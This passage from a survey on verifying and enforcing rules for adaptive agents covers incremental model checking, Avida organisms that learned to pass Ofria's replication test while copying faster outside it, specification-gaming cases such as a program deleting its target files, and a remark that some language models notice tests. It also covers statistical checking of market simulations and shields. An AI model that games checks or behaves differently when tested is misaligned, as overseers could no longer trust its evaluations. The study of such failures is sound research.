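Gordon timed the methods on groups of three randomly generated agents, each with 25 or 45 states, and 12 possible joint actions. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states. The table gives average times for that size, each based on 30 runs covering five laws:

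| Change | Type of law | Full recheck | Incremental recheck | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one entry, separate plans | Invariance | 0.40 seconds | 0.0018 seconds | 230 times |
| Any one entry, separate plans | Response | 0.77 seconds | 0.093 seconds | 8 times |
| Wider condition, joint plan | Invariance | 0.21 seconds | 0.000002 seconds | 100,000 times |
| Wider condition, joint plan | Response | 2,871 seconds | 0.000006 seconds | 480 million times |

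The half-billion-fold speed-up that Gordon reports comes from the last row. With 25 states per agent, the same test was about 14 million times faster than a full recheck.

The comparison probably overstates the fast test's advantage. The full recheck took 48 minutes because it found every breach, an average of 12,553, and each required a further search. When the changes caused no breaches, as in the second row, a full recheck took less than a second. A checker that stopped at the first breach would probably have taken much less than 48 minutes.

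The fast test also rejected 22 of the 30 changes to the larger plans, and half of its predictions were false alarms. Gordon replies that an agent can try a long series of alternatives in less time than one full recheck takes. This is a good answer if the test accepts an alternative that is useful to the agent.

This test is not reliable for agents with separate plans, because widening one agent's condition may create a new arrow in the joint plan. These agents need the general method, which gave speed-ups of 230 times and 8 times.

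### What the guarantee depends on

State explosion still limits the number of agents. Ten agents with 45 states each would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ joint states. Incremental checking reduces the work but does not remove the exponential growth, because when one agent changes one state, the checker still has to update a joint state for every combination of the other agents' states.

The agents must also move in step and either see each other's actions or tell each other what they did. If the lander missed a message from the intermediary, it could follow the wrong arrow, and the proof would no longer apply. The result for two robots running the alpha algorithm depended on a similar assumption, since they stayed in contact only if they moved at the same time.

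Gordon's method requires finite plans and does not cover random choices or deadlines. A law could require the lander to receive eventually, but could not require it to do so within ten steps. The laws also cover actions, not their consequences, and Gordon leaves open which properties would best express Asimov's laws.

The agents have to learn gradually, each making one small change to its plan at a time, and agents with separate plans take turns. Gordon considered this practical in surroundings that change slowly. If the surroundings change suddenly, the agents might need several mutations at once, and Gordon had not worked out the best way to recheck those.

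Gordon left plan repair to future work. If a mutation fails its check, the agent can go back to its previous plan and try another mutation. If every mutation fails, the agent still has a plan that obeys the laws, but that plan may no longer suit its surroundings.

### Repairing rules in 2026

Recent work has paid more attention to repair. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) represents an agent's controller as a finite set of rules. When a diagnostic test detects a failure, the method makes an edit from a fixed list: adding a rule, deleting a rule or changing the rules' order of priority. It then tests the edited controller on simulations held back for this purpose.

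Garrone tried this on a simplified business that manages its stock with limited money. Some failures came from a lack of resources, and no single edit could repair them. Other edits helped but broke a different limit, so the method rejected them. One edit succeeded, repairing a controller whose orders had become erratic after its rule for smoothing them was removed. The repaired controller passed a sample of runs, which is weaker evidence than Gordon's search of every joint state.

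*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) combines repair with model checking and allows for chance. In the main example, an agent must visit three places on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 15% chance of slipping to each side. The laws require at least an 80% chance of reaching each place and at least a 70% chance of avoiding the obstacle on the way there.

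A language model writes a list of rules for the agent, based on a few small maps. Before each run on a new map, a model checker calculates whether the current list satisfies the laws. If it doesn't, the program searches a library of earlier lists for one that does. If there is none, the language model writes a new list, using information about where its previous attempts failed. The program then improves the best attempts through small edits, such as dropping a rule or swapping two. If the result still fails, by default the agent does not start.

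For grids, the lists passed the check on about 90% of new maps, most of which were larger than the training maps. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds to produce a new one. On maps that shared a layout pattern, the average pass rate was 89% with repair and 72% without it, although the rate without repair varied widely. The method did worse on a version of Pac-Man, where no list passed for games longer than 20 steps.

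Arya and colleagues also report a 100% pass rate on a Mars rover benchmark. The goal in that benchmark is to make the rover's software fail by giving two users conflicting access at the same time. A list passes if it causes this failure with at least 95% of the highest possible probability. The pass rate therefore shows that the method can find bad cases reliably, not that the rover was safe.

Unlike Gordon's, their method can check plans that involve chance, but it checks one controller at a time, and the rules stay fixed during a run. It also needs an accurate model of each new environment before the run begins.

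*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair* (2025) changes the specification instead of the plan. Its specifications pair assumptions about the environment with guarantees about the system. When events violate an assumption, the method revises the assumptions and, if necessary, the guarantees. This could keep an agent working in unforeseen conditions, but the law it obeys afterwards may be weaker than the one people approved.

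## Testing digital organisms that adapt to the test

Gordon's rovers change one entry in a plan at a time, so a model checker can search everything that could happen as a result. No checker could search all the ways an evolving population might develop, because thousands of programs change at random. An experimenter can instead test each new program as it appears and remove those that break the law. This works only while passing the test reliably predicts what a program does afterwards.

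### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is a software platform for experiments on evolution. Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown began developing it in 1993. In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke describe a world of cells that each hold at most one organism. The organism is a short program that runs on its own simulated processor. Its genome is a list of instructions, typically 50 to 1,000, drawn from a default set of 26. To reproduce, the program must copy this list one instruction at a time and split off the copy. Copying is deliberately unreliable, so a random instruction sometimes replaces the correct one. The new organism usually takes over an occupied cell, killing the previous occupant.

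Space is limited, so programs that copy themselves faster tend to take over. A program can get faster by copying in fewer steps or by earning a faster processor. It earns one by performing tasks, which means reading numbers from the environment and outputting the result of certain logical operations on them. Suppose a program needs 400 steps to copy itself, and a mutant needs 440 because it also performs a task. If the reward doubles the mutant's processor speed, it will reproduce about 1.8 times as often as the original.

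Avida rewards correct outputs, however the program arrives at them. In one experiment, 23 of 50 populations evolved a complicated operation that checks whether two numbers match bit by bit, and no two populations did it the same way. In another 50 populations, the experimenters rewarded only that operation, not simpler ones, and it never evolved.

Some laws can be built into the simulated world. In Tierra, an earlier world of self-copying programs, some organisms evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions. Avida's default settings stop organisms from reading or writing each other's genomes, so parasites of this kind cannot arise and there is no need to test for them.

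A law about how fast an organism copies itself is harder to build in, because the speed depends on how all its instructions work together. To check laws like this, an experimenter can run one organism in Avida's test environment without affecting the population. Ofria and Wilke report that this works remarkably well in most circumstances, but they list several limits. Because of the halting problem, no test can always tell whether a program will ever reproduce, so if it hasn't done so within a time limit, the experimenter has to assume that it won't. The test environment also does not properly simulate shortages of resources, and it leaves out interactions with other organisms.

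### A law against faster copying

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report what happened when Ofria used a test environment to impose a law. He was studying how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. They could become better at withstanding harmful mutations, but they could also perform more tasks and copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study the first kind of adaptation without the second, so he tried to prevent any mutant from copying itself faster than its parent:

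1. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused.
2. It measured the mutant's replication rate in the test environment.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, Avida removed it. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but later rose. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. In the main world they received other numbers and copied themselves faster than the law allowed. The rule removed only mutants that were faster than their parents, so a mutant that seemed not to replicate at all could pass.

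The organisms adapted to the test without needing to understand it. Once a mutation happened to make copying depend on the input numbers, the test left in the organisms that had it and removed equally fast ones that lacked it.

Ofria then changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the main world. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Because Avida tested only new mutants, an organism that passed once could then make exact copies of itself without another test.

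Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, during the run, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. This probably worked because an organism could no longer gain by replicating slowly at one moment and quickly at another. The method is closer to enforcement during the run, as with a shield, than to a test beforehand.

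The account comes from Ofria, one of the paper's authors, but it gives no figures for how many populations evolved this way or how much faster they became. An earlier article in Discover (2005), also based on what Ofria said, reports that the organisms responded to the test's input numbers, but says that they then stopped processing numbers, not that they stopped replicating. Either response would have got them through the test. The article does not mention a successful fix, and quotes Ofria as saying "I can't get them to stop adapting".

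### Rules that evolved agents met too literally

The episode is one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues selected from 90 submissions, after asking for stories on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They chose stories of surprising results, so the collection shows that such failures happen but not how often. They think surprises are common in the field and suggest a survey to measure how common.

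In several of the stories, evolved agents satisfied a specification as written but not as intended. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving new versions of them, favouring those that pass more tests. Researchers tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. The tests should also have required the output to contain all the numbers from the input.

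In another GenProg experiment, a program scored well if its output closely matched a target stored in a file. One program deleted the target files when it ran. Every program then received a perfect score, although they were all still broken. A better description of the correct output would not have prevented this, because the program had interfered with the test.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures that jumped, but sometimes produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored creatures by how far the block that started closest to the ground rose above it. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as well, but they weren't jumping either. Each had a heavy "head" on top of a long pole. The creature kicked the foot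 of the pole off the ground and somersaulted as it fell, lifting the foot high into the air. Judged by scores alone, the creatures had improved greatly, and Krcah discovered the problem by watching them move. Lehman and colleagues recommend that experimenters routinely do this and look for ways an agent could exploit the design of an experiment.

In the third case, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects in every generation so that networks could not inherit the answers. Some networks scored highly even though they ignored most of what their sensors detected. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second item. Randomising the order solved the problem.

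### When a pass is evidence

Passing a test is evidence that an organism will obey a law only if organisms that obey the law are more likely to pass than those that don't. Ofria's test probably met this condition at first, when most of the faster mutants would have shown their speed. It stopped being reliable for two reasons.

One factor was that the test and the main world looked different to the organisms. An experimenter may not notice such a difference or may think it unimportant, as with a fixed set of input numbers, but an agent's behaviour can come to depend on anything that affects it, even when the agent has nothing to gain by behaving differently outside the test. Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit that distinguished perfectly between two frequencies. But it worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of the particular chip.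 Its good results there were therefore poor evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

The other reason was that the test selected for organisms that could pass it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 mutants break a law and a test catches 99 of them. Only one of the 901 that pass is a lawbreaker, so a pass is very good evidence that a mutant obeys the law. But if that lawbreaker and its descendants leave twice as many offspring as the others, and those offspring also pass, then after ten generations there are 1,024 lawbreakers for every 900 lawful organisms. Most of the organisms that pass the same test are now lawbreakers.

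The selection pressure to evade a test depends on what the law forbids. Ofria's law forbade faster copying, which selection favours in the main world, so any mutant that evaded the test had a large advantage. A law against harmful mutations should create much less pressure, because a mutant that evades the test still has the harmful mutation and will tend to be outcompeted.

Even a law of that kind can restrict evolution. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared populations of digital organisms in which harmful mutations were disallowed with populations that evolved without this restriction. The unrestricted populations became fitter, because some harmful mutations later combined with others to produce improvements that were otherwise out of reach. Removing every organism that is less fit than its parent may therefore also prevent later improvements.

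Both problems also arise outside Avida. Some language models remark that they are being tested, which raises a similar doubt about whether they will behave the same way outside the test.

### Varied, held-out and one-time tests

One could argue, and be partly right, that Ofria's first test was simply bad and that a better one would make a pass informative again.

Varying a test works when it removes a pattern the agent has been relying on. Randomising the order of food and poison worked because a network could then score well only by learning which was which. Randomising Ofria's inputs was not enough, because an organism could still pass by luck and benefit from having passed.

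Testing each mutant several times makes it less likely to pass by luck. An organism that performs a forbidden task half the time has about a one in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent tests. If it performs the task only 10% of the time, its chance is about 35%, and at 1% it is about 90%. Repeated tests could therefore catch most organisms that break the law often, while letting through many that break it rarely. This may be good enough for a law about average replication rates, where rare breaches make little difference, but not for a law that an organism must never break.

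An experimenter can try every possible input when there are few enough of them. Babak Hodjat's system evolved what seemed to be too few rules to solve a signal-switching problem. The experimenters suspected a scoring error, but they tested the solution on every possible case and found no errors. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied them. The result covers every input as long as the software keeps applying the rules in that order.

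Held-out tests, which play no part in deciding which organisms survive, can show whether a population has adapted to the usual tests without learning the intended behaviour. But they must leave out any pattern that lets organisms pass the usual tests without that behaviour. If the held-out sequences had also alternated between food and poison, the networks that ate every second item would have passed them too. The tests also stop being held out if the experimenter uses the results to remove organisms and then lets the survivors go on evolving.

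A one-time test avoids this further selection. The experimenter stops evolution, takes a random sample of organisms and tests them in conditions drawn from those they will face. If the organisms cannot distinguish these conditions from the real ones, the result is good evidence about that population, within sampling error. It does not cover later mutants. Testing those and removing the ones that fail would restore the selection pressure that undermined Ofria's test.

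The test must also happen only once. An experimenter whose population fails may evolve another from scratch and repeat the test until one passes. If every population breaks the law and the test wrongly passes one in 20, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 populations will pass.

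## Estimating rule violations in simulated markets

Simulated markets suit one-time tests on random samples because a researcher can reset a market and rerun it thousands of times with different random numbers. In these models, booms and crashes arise from many traders' separate decisions. Researchers usually can't prove that a crash will never happen, but they can estimate how often crashes happen and state how far off the estimate might be.

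### A market with fast and slow traders

Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues (2014), in *Rock around the Clock*, built a model stock market to study flash crashes, in which prices plunge and recover within minutes. In the model, 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones trade a single asset through a limit order book, which lists all unfilled offers to buy and sell. Each trading session represents about a minute.

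Slow traders act at fixed intervals and use one of two strategies. A chartist follows the trend, ordering α(P₁ − P₂) units plus random noise, where P₁ is the last closing price, P₂ is the one before it and α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A fundamentalist compares the price with the asset's underlying value, F, and orders α(F − P₁) units plus noise. A negative order is a sale. Suppose the closing price falls from 100 to 98, F is 101 and α is 0.5 for both strategies. Leaving out the noise, a chartist sells 1 unit and a fundamentalist buys 1.5. After each session, slow traders become more likely to use whichever strategy would have earned more.

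Each fast trader trades only when the last price change was bigger than its own threshold, not on a timetable. It then buys or sells with equal probability. The size of its order depends on the volume available on the other side of the order book, and the order's price is close to the best one available. Fast traders' unfilled orders expire sooner than slow traders' orders.

Jacob Leal and colleagues ran this market 50 times, for 1,200 sessions each. They counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5% and then recovered within 30 sessions. Each run had 8.8 crashes on average, and none occurred when they removed the fast traders. The crashes happened when fast traders bunched together on the selling side and left a wide gap between the best offers to buy and to sell.

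A regulator might impose the law that the closing price never falls by 5% or more within 30 sessions. The count of flash crashes doesn't quite measure breaches of this law because it leaves out falls that don't reverse, so the market of slow traders could have broken the law even though it had no flash crashes. The model also defines the closing price as the highest price paid during the session, so a plunge that reverses within one session may not show up at all.

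### Which market laws can be proved

In *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, Inverso and colleagues distinguish laws that follow from a market's design from those that also depend on what traders do. One design law is that once the market has processed its orders, the highest offer to buy is below the lowest offer to sell. Another is that trades always go to the orders with the highest priority. The matching program controls both, so a proof about that program could hold for any traders. A limit on price falls also depends on what traders do, because a correct matching program will still carry out a wave of panic selling.

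A realistic market has many traders of different kinds, and new ones can join at any time. The resulting explosion in the number of possible states makes an exhaustive search impractical. Small local changes can also have large effects on the whole market. Some laws, such as lasting stability, have no deadline, so checking them may require unlimited observation. Simulation is still the most common method, but Inverso and colleagues consider it only marginally effective because it covers so few of the possible runs.

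One proposed research programme, which is not yet a finished method, would check a few standard market designs against a common list of conditions, such as that matching respects priority and that unmatched orders stay in the book. Candidate designs include the continuous order book, which handles each order as it arrives, and the frequent batch auction, which collects orders for a short time and matches them together so that speed matters less. Proofs and simulations would both use formal descriptions of the same design, which would help separate its effects from those of the traders' behaviour. Exhaustive analysis of a small market could also complement simulation of a large one. The programme could produce proofs about matching programs, but checking compliance with the regulator's law would probably still require sampling.

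### Calculating the number of runs

Statistical model checking can supply the estimate. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, used it alongside exhaustive model checking on a swarm of drones, and Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*, combined simulation with statistical checks to estimate how likely a swarm's emergent behaviours are. For the regulator's law, the steps are:

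1. Write a program that reads a finished run and returns 1 if the price ever fell by 5% within 30 sessions, and 0 otherwise. Each run needs a fixed end, such as session 1,200.
2. Choose an acceptable error, ε, and an acceptable chance, δ, that the real error is larger.
3. Calculate the number of runs, N.
4. Run the market N times, resetting it and changing the random seed each time.
5. Divide the number of runs with a breach by N.

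Step 3 can use Hoeffding's bound. Let p be the true probability of a breach and p̂ the fraction of sampled runs that have one. If the runs are independent, the chance that p̂ is too high by ε or more is at most e^(−2Nε²). The same limit applies to the chance that it is too low by ε or more. Adding the two gives:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

The researcher wants the right-hand side to be no more than δ. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives −2Nε² ≤ ln(δ/2), which rearranges to:

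N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The top of the fraction is ln 40, or about 3.689, and the bottom is 0.0002, so N must be at least 18,445. The number of traders doesn't appear in the formula, although it affects how long each run takes. Raising the confidence to 99% increases N only to 26,492, but halving the error quadruples N.

Hoeffding's bound gives a valid guarantee but requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible number of breaches. It gives the same guarantee with at most 9,701 runs.

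### The cost of rare breaches

An error of 0.01 is too large for a law that the market should almost never break, because the true violation rate could be nearly one run in 100 even if the estimate is zero. Reducing the error enough soon requires an impractical number of runs. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) calculates that Hoeffding's bound requires about 3.8 trillion runs for an error of one in a million with 99.9% confidence.

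A researcher who sees no breaches can make the weaker claim that the breach rate is below some limit. If a breach has probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n clean runs the researcher can claim with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, the 50 runs without fast traders show only that fewer than about 6% of such runs would contain a flash crash.

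| Claim, with 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| The estimate is within 0.1 of the true rate | 185 |
| The estimate is within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| The estimate is within 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
| The rate is below 1 in 100 | 299, all clean |
| The rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995, all clean |
| The rate is below 1 in a million | About 3 million, all clean |

If each run takes an hour, as in some large economic models, 3 million runs would take one processor about 340 years. A single breach in those runs would also rule out claiming, with 95% confidence, that the breach rate is below one in a million. Someone who planned 4.75 million runs from the start could still make that claim after one breach, but adding the extra runs only after seeing a breach would lower the true confidence below 95%.

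### Simulating rare crashes more efficiently

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that very reliable systems can have failure probabilities from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻²⁰ or lower. Rare-event simulation, which has two main methods, can estimate some of these probabilities with far fewer runs than ordinary simulation.

Importance sampling makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a crash can happen only after a news shock that occurs in one run in 1,000. The researcher could make the shock occur in one run in ten and count each crash as one hundredth of a crash. Knowing which probabilities to change is much harder in a market with thousands of interacting traders. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) points out that adjusting a model's existing parameters may never produce the ideal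 version of the model for sampling. Finding the best adjustment typically requires going through every transition in the model, which sampling is meant to avoid.

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities alone and divides the crash into stages. In the version called Fixed Effort, a researcher might do the following:

1. Run 1,000 markets until the price has fallen by 1% within 30 sessions or the run ends. Save the complete state of each market that gets that far.
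2. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with new random numbers, and see what fraction reach a 2% fall.
3. Repeat this for 3%, 4% and 5%.
4. Multiply the five fractions together.

If one run in ten succeeds at each of five stages, the estimated probability of a crash is one in 100,000. This estimate uses 5,000 partial runs, whereas 100,000 ordinary runs would produce only one crash on average. The restarted runs share parts of their history, so they are not independent, and the confidence interval must account for that.

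The method relies on an importance function, which scores how close each state is to the rare event. According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), the method's efficiency depends strongly on the scores at which runs are split. The size of the price fall may be a poor score for a flash crash. In the model from *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), offers to buy almost disappear just before the price collapses. A market with few offers to buy could therefore be much closer to a crash than one whose price has fallen by 2%, so the score should probably include the number of these offers.

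*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) argues that some earlier methods for generating importance functions automatically are ineffective when the rare event depends on unlikely timing, and offers a method that takes the model's timers into account. Estimating the probability of a crash that happens only if many slow traders act at the same moment might require this kind of function.

### MultiVeStA's checks of published models

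MultiVeStA is a statistical model checker that works with existing simulators. It needs only to reset the simulator with a new seed, advance it by one step and read a value such as the price. It runs simulations in blocks until the confidence interval is as narrow as the user wants. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2021) applied it to two published models and corrected conclusions about both.

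The smaller model is a betting market that Kets and colleagues studied in 2014. In the version Vandin and colleagues checked, three bettors repeatedly bet on whether an event will happen. The event has the same probability every time, but one bettor believes it is 30%, another 50% and the third 80%. The fraction of their wealth that each bettor stakes on the event is 0.01 times their own belief plus 0.99 times the market price, and they stake the rest against it. The price is the average of the three beliefs, weighted by wealth. At the start the bettors are about equally rich, so the price is 0.536. If the event then happens, the most confident bettor's wealth grows by only about 0.5%.

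Because wealth moves so slowly, the market takes a long time to settle. Kets and colleagues ignored the first 90,000 rounds of each run, averaged the next 10,000, and did this for 1,000 runs. Their results suggested that all three bettors could keep some wealth in the long run. MultiVeStA instead kept lengthening a run until averages over successive stretches passed statistical tests for having settled. This took more than 4 million rounds. When the event's true probability was 60%, the two approaches gave these average shares of wealth:

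| Bettor's belief | Ignoring 90,000 rounds | Ignoring over 4 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.9% | 0% |
| 50% | 51.9% | 66.8% |
| 80% | 39.2% | 33.2% |

Kets and colleagues had also concluded that the average price matches the event's true probability whenever that probability lies between the lowest and highest beliefs. Analysis with MultiVeStA showed that the price generally differs from the probability, but only slightly. Bottazzi and Giachini had already corrected both conclusions in 2019 and proved that at most two bettors can keep their wealth in the long run. The analysis confirmed their correction and showed that the mistake arose because every run stopped too early, so more runs of the same length would not have fixed it.

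Caiani and colleagues published the larger model, an economy of households, firms and banks, in 2016, using 100 runs. MultiVeStA needed up to 378 runs to reach the precision that Vandin and colleagues had chosen for unemployment and bankruptcies. The overall pattern was the same, but one conclusion changed. Caiani and colleagues had reported that the economy tends to avoid its early recession if agents are more averse to risk. The new comparison suggested that the recession still happens and lasts as long, but that bankruptcies rise and fall more gradually. Running simulations in parallel cut the analysis from about 15 days to 16 hours.

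Two studies mostly supported earlier findings. *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 agents that either use a known technology or search for a better one. It confirmed that the economy grows fastest when agents have about a 10% chance per step of leaving to explore. For some settings, the runs varied too much for the tool to reach the chosen precision. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) examined a much more detailed economy. It needed about 1,450 to 14,000 runs on average, depending on the experiment and the quantity measured, whereas researchers exploring such models often use 50 or 100. Its results refined earlier work on the importance of credit.

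All these studies estimated averages, such as mean unemployment, not how often a law was broken. MultiVeStA can estimate that too if the simulator outputs 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, but Budde and colleagues class its default stopping rule as unsound, because checking repeatedly and stopping once the confidence interval looks narrow enough can produce wrong answers more often than the stated confidence level allows. The problem is worse when breaches are rare. In the algorithm that Vandin and colleagues published, the first block has 20 runs by default. If none of them contains a breach, the results have no variation, so the interval has zero width and the program stops and reports a rate of zero. A breach that occurs in 1% of runs would be missed this way about 82% of the time. Fixing the number of runs in advance and using the Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this.

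### What the sampled runs represent

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. A million sessions from one long run cannot replace many separate runs, because each session depends on the ones before it. Vandin and colleagues showed this with another betting market, in which the price eventually settles near either 0.2 or 0.5, depending on early luck. One long run gave an average price of 0.498, while 2,604 separate runs gave 0.426. The long run had settled near 0.5 and contained no sign that the price could have settled near 0.2.

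The model must also behave like the real market. The model in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* reproduces the sudden fall and recovery of the flash crash of 6 May 2010, but not the long period of volatility that followed. Its traders have no lasting reaction to a crash, so more runs would not produce that volatility. A law limiting volatility in the hours after a crash could therefore hold in the model but be broken in the real market.

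*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) describes 500 independent runs of a market with 100 traders, whose assumed behaviour in each phase of a crash comes from a language model. Repeating the simulation reduces the error due to chance, but it can't show whether real Bitcoin traders behave that way.

Finally, the traders must not change in ways that the runs left out. In Jacob Leal and colleagues' model, slow traders can switch between two strategies. The sample includes those switches, but not a third strategy that someone invents later. Changes to existing habits can also matter, since flash crashes in the model became more frequent, though shorter, when fast traders cancelled their orders sooner.

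Replacing a written rule with a language model is a larger change. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, using a model of neighbourhood segregation in which one of roughly 320 agents relied on a language model to judge which neighbours were similar to it. They found no detectable effect on the overall results, but only after rejecting two smaller language models that misjudged neighbours or got stuck. The time for 20 runs rose from about 2 seconds to 8,917 seconds. At that speed, 18,445 runs would take more than three months.

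Traders who keep learning could also adapt to the test, as Ofria's digital organisms did. A sample taken before they learned would be weak evidence of what they do afterwards. The regulator would have to sample the market again after each important change, or check orders as the traders place them.

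## Blocking violations by learning agents as they act

Checking actions as agents take them is attractive when nobody can predict what the agents will learn to do. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example, in which researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40% of them. After that, hiders score 1 at each step if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers score the opposite.

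The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Nothing rewarded them for touching a box or a ramp, but they went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Approximate number of games played |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
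| Seekers climb into the forts using ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

With the default settings, the agents reached the fourth strategy after 34 hours of training. Baker and colleagues expected it to be the last and were surprised when seekers learned to surf on boxes. In their simulation, an agent can push itself along even when it is not touching the ground, so a seeker can climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it and ride it across the arena. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies.

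Suppose the law were that no seeker ever enters a fort once the ramps are locked away. After 110 million games, a large random sample might well have contained no breach, but the seekers learned how to break the law about 270 million games later.

### Lawful parts and an unlawful whole

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace such surprises to the way designers divide up a task. The designer has a global specification in mind, but each agent sees only part of the world and needs its own reward. The designer therefore gives each agent a local specification, made up of rewards and observations, and these only approximate the global one. Altmann and colleagues call it "emergence" when the agents satisfy all the local specifications but the system breaks the global one. This definition is narrower than those discussed earlier, since it excludes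 a flock that behaves as its designer intended.

In the main example, two rooms share one doorway, and two agents must each reach a target in the other room. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target. The agents learn separately, and each finds a shortest path, which is the best solution for an agent on its own. But they start at the same distance from the doorway, so they arrive together and block each other until the run ends at step 30.

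Altmann and colleagues fixed this by giving one of the learning agents an extra target to visit first. The detour added two steps to its route, and both agents then finished in an average of 13 steps. For agents that plan their routes instead of learning them, they changed how much a step counted in different parts of the grid, so the two routes no longer counted as equally long. These agents took about 17 steps.

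Such fixes deal with failures already seen. In another task, one agent trailed the other and never collected a coin. A new way of choosing targets helped, but Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can still fail when the agents' paths cross just before a coin. None of these changes rules out another blockage with a third agent or a different starting position.

### A shield for one doorway

A shield restricts the agents' actions and leaves their rewards alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives a method for building one, which in outline has four steps:

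1. Build a finite model of the part of the world that matters to the law.
2. Remove every state that breaks the law.
3. Remove every state from which no choice of actions is certain to lead to a remaining state. Repeat until there is nothing more to remove. The states left over are the winning region, from which the agents can keep to the law for ever.
4. During the run, permit only actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

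Suppose robots A and B both have to pass through one doorway. Each has its own lane, and the lanes meet only at the doorway. Under the law, the robots must never be in the doorway together. A robot can be two squares away, one square away or in the doorway, and in each place it can be moving or stopped. It may also have gone through already. That gives seven states for each robot and 49 joint states.

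At every step, each robot chooses to drive or brake. Driving takes it one square forward. A stopped robot that brakes stays where it is, but a moving robot that brakes slides one more square before it stops.

Four of the 49 states break the law, because both robots are in the doorway. One more is already hopeless. If both robots are moving and one square away, they will both be in the doorway at the next step whatever they choose. Going back another step removes nothing else, because a robot moving two squares away can still stop in time. The winning region is the other 44 states. The table shows some of the choices that the shield must block:

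| Robot A | Robot B | Blocked choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two squares away, moving | Two squares away, moving | Both drive |
| One square away, stopped | One square away, moving | A drives |
| One square away, stopped | One square away, stopped | Both drive |
| In the doorway, stopped | One square away, moving | A brakes |

The shield can hide blocked actions from the robots before they choose, or replace a blocked action after they choose it. Either way, if the run starts in the winning region, every permitted action keeps it there, so the law always holds.

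Researchers describe this calculation as solving a game because it assumes the worst about everything the robots do not control. If the brakes sometimes took an extra step to work, the calculation would assume the delay came at the worst moment, so the shield would have to make one robot brake a square earlier.

This shield would not have prevented the failure that Altmann and colleagues observed, because two robots that wait forever one square from the doorway do not break the law.

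### Central and factored shields

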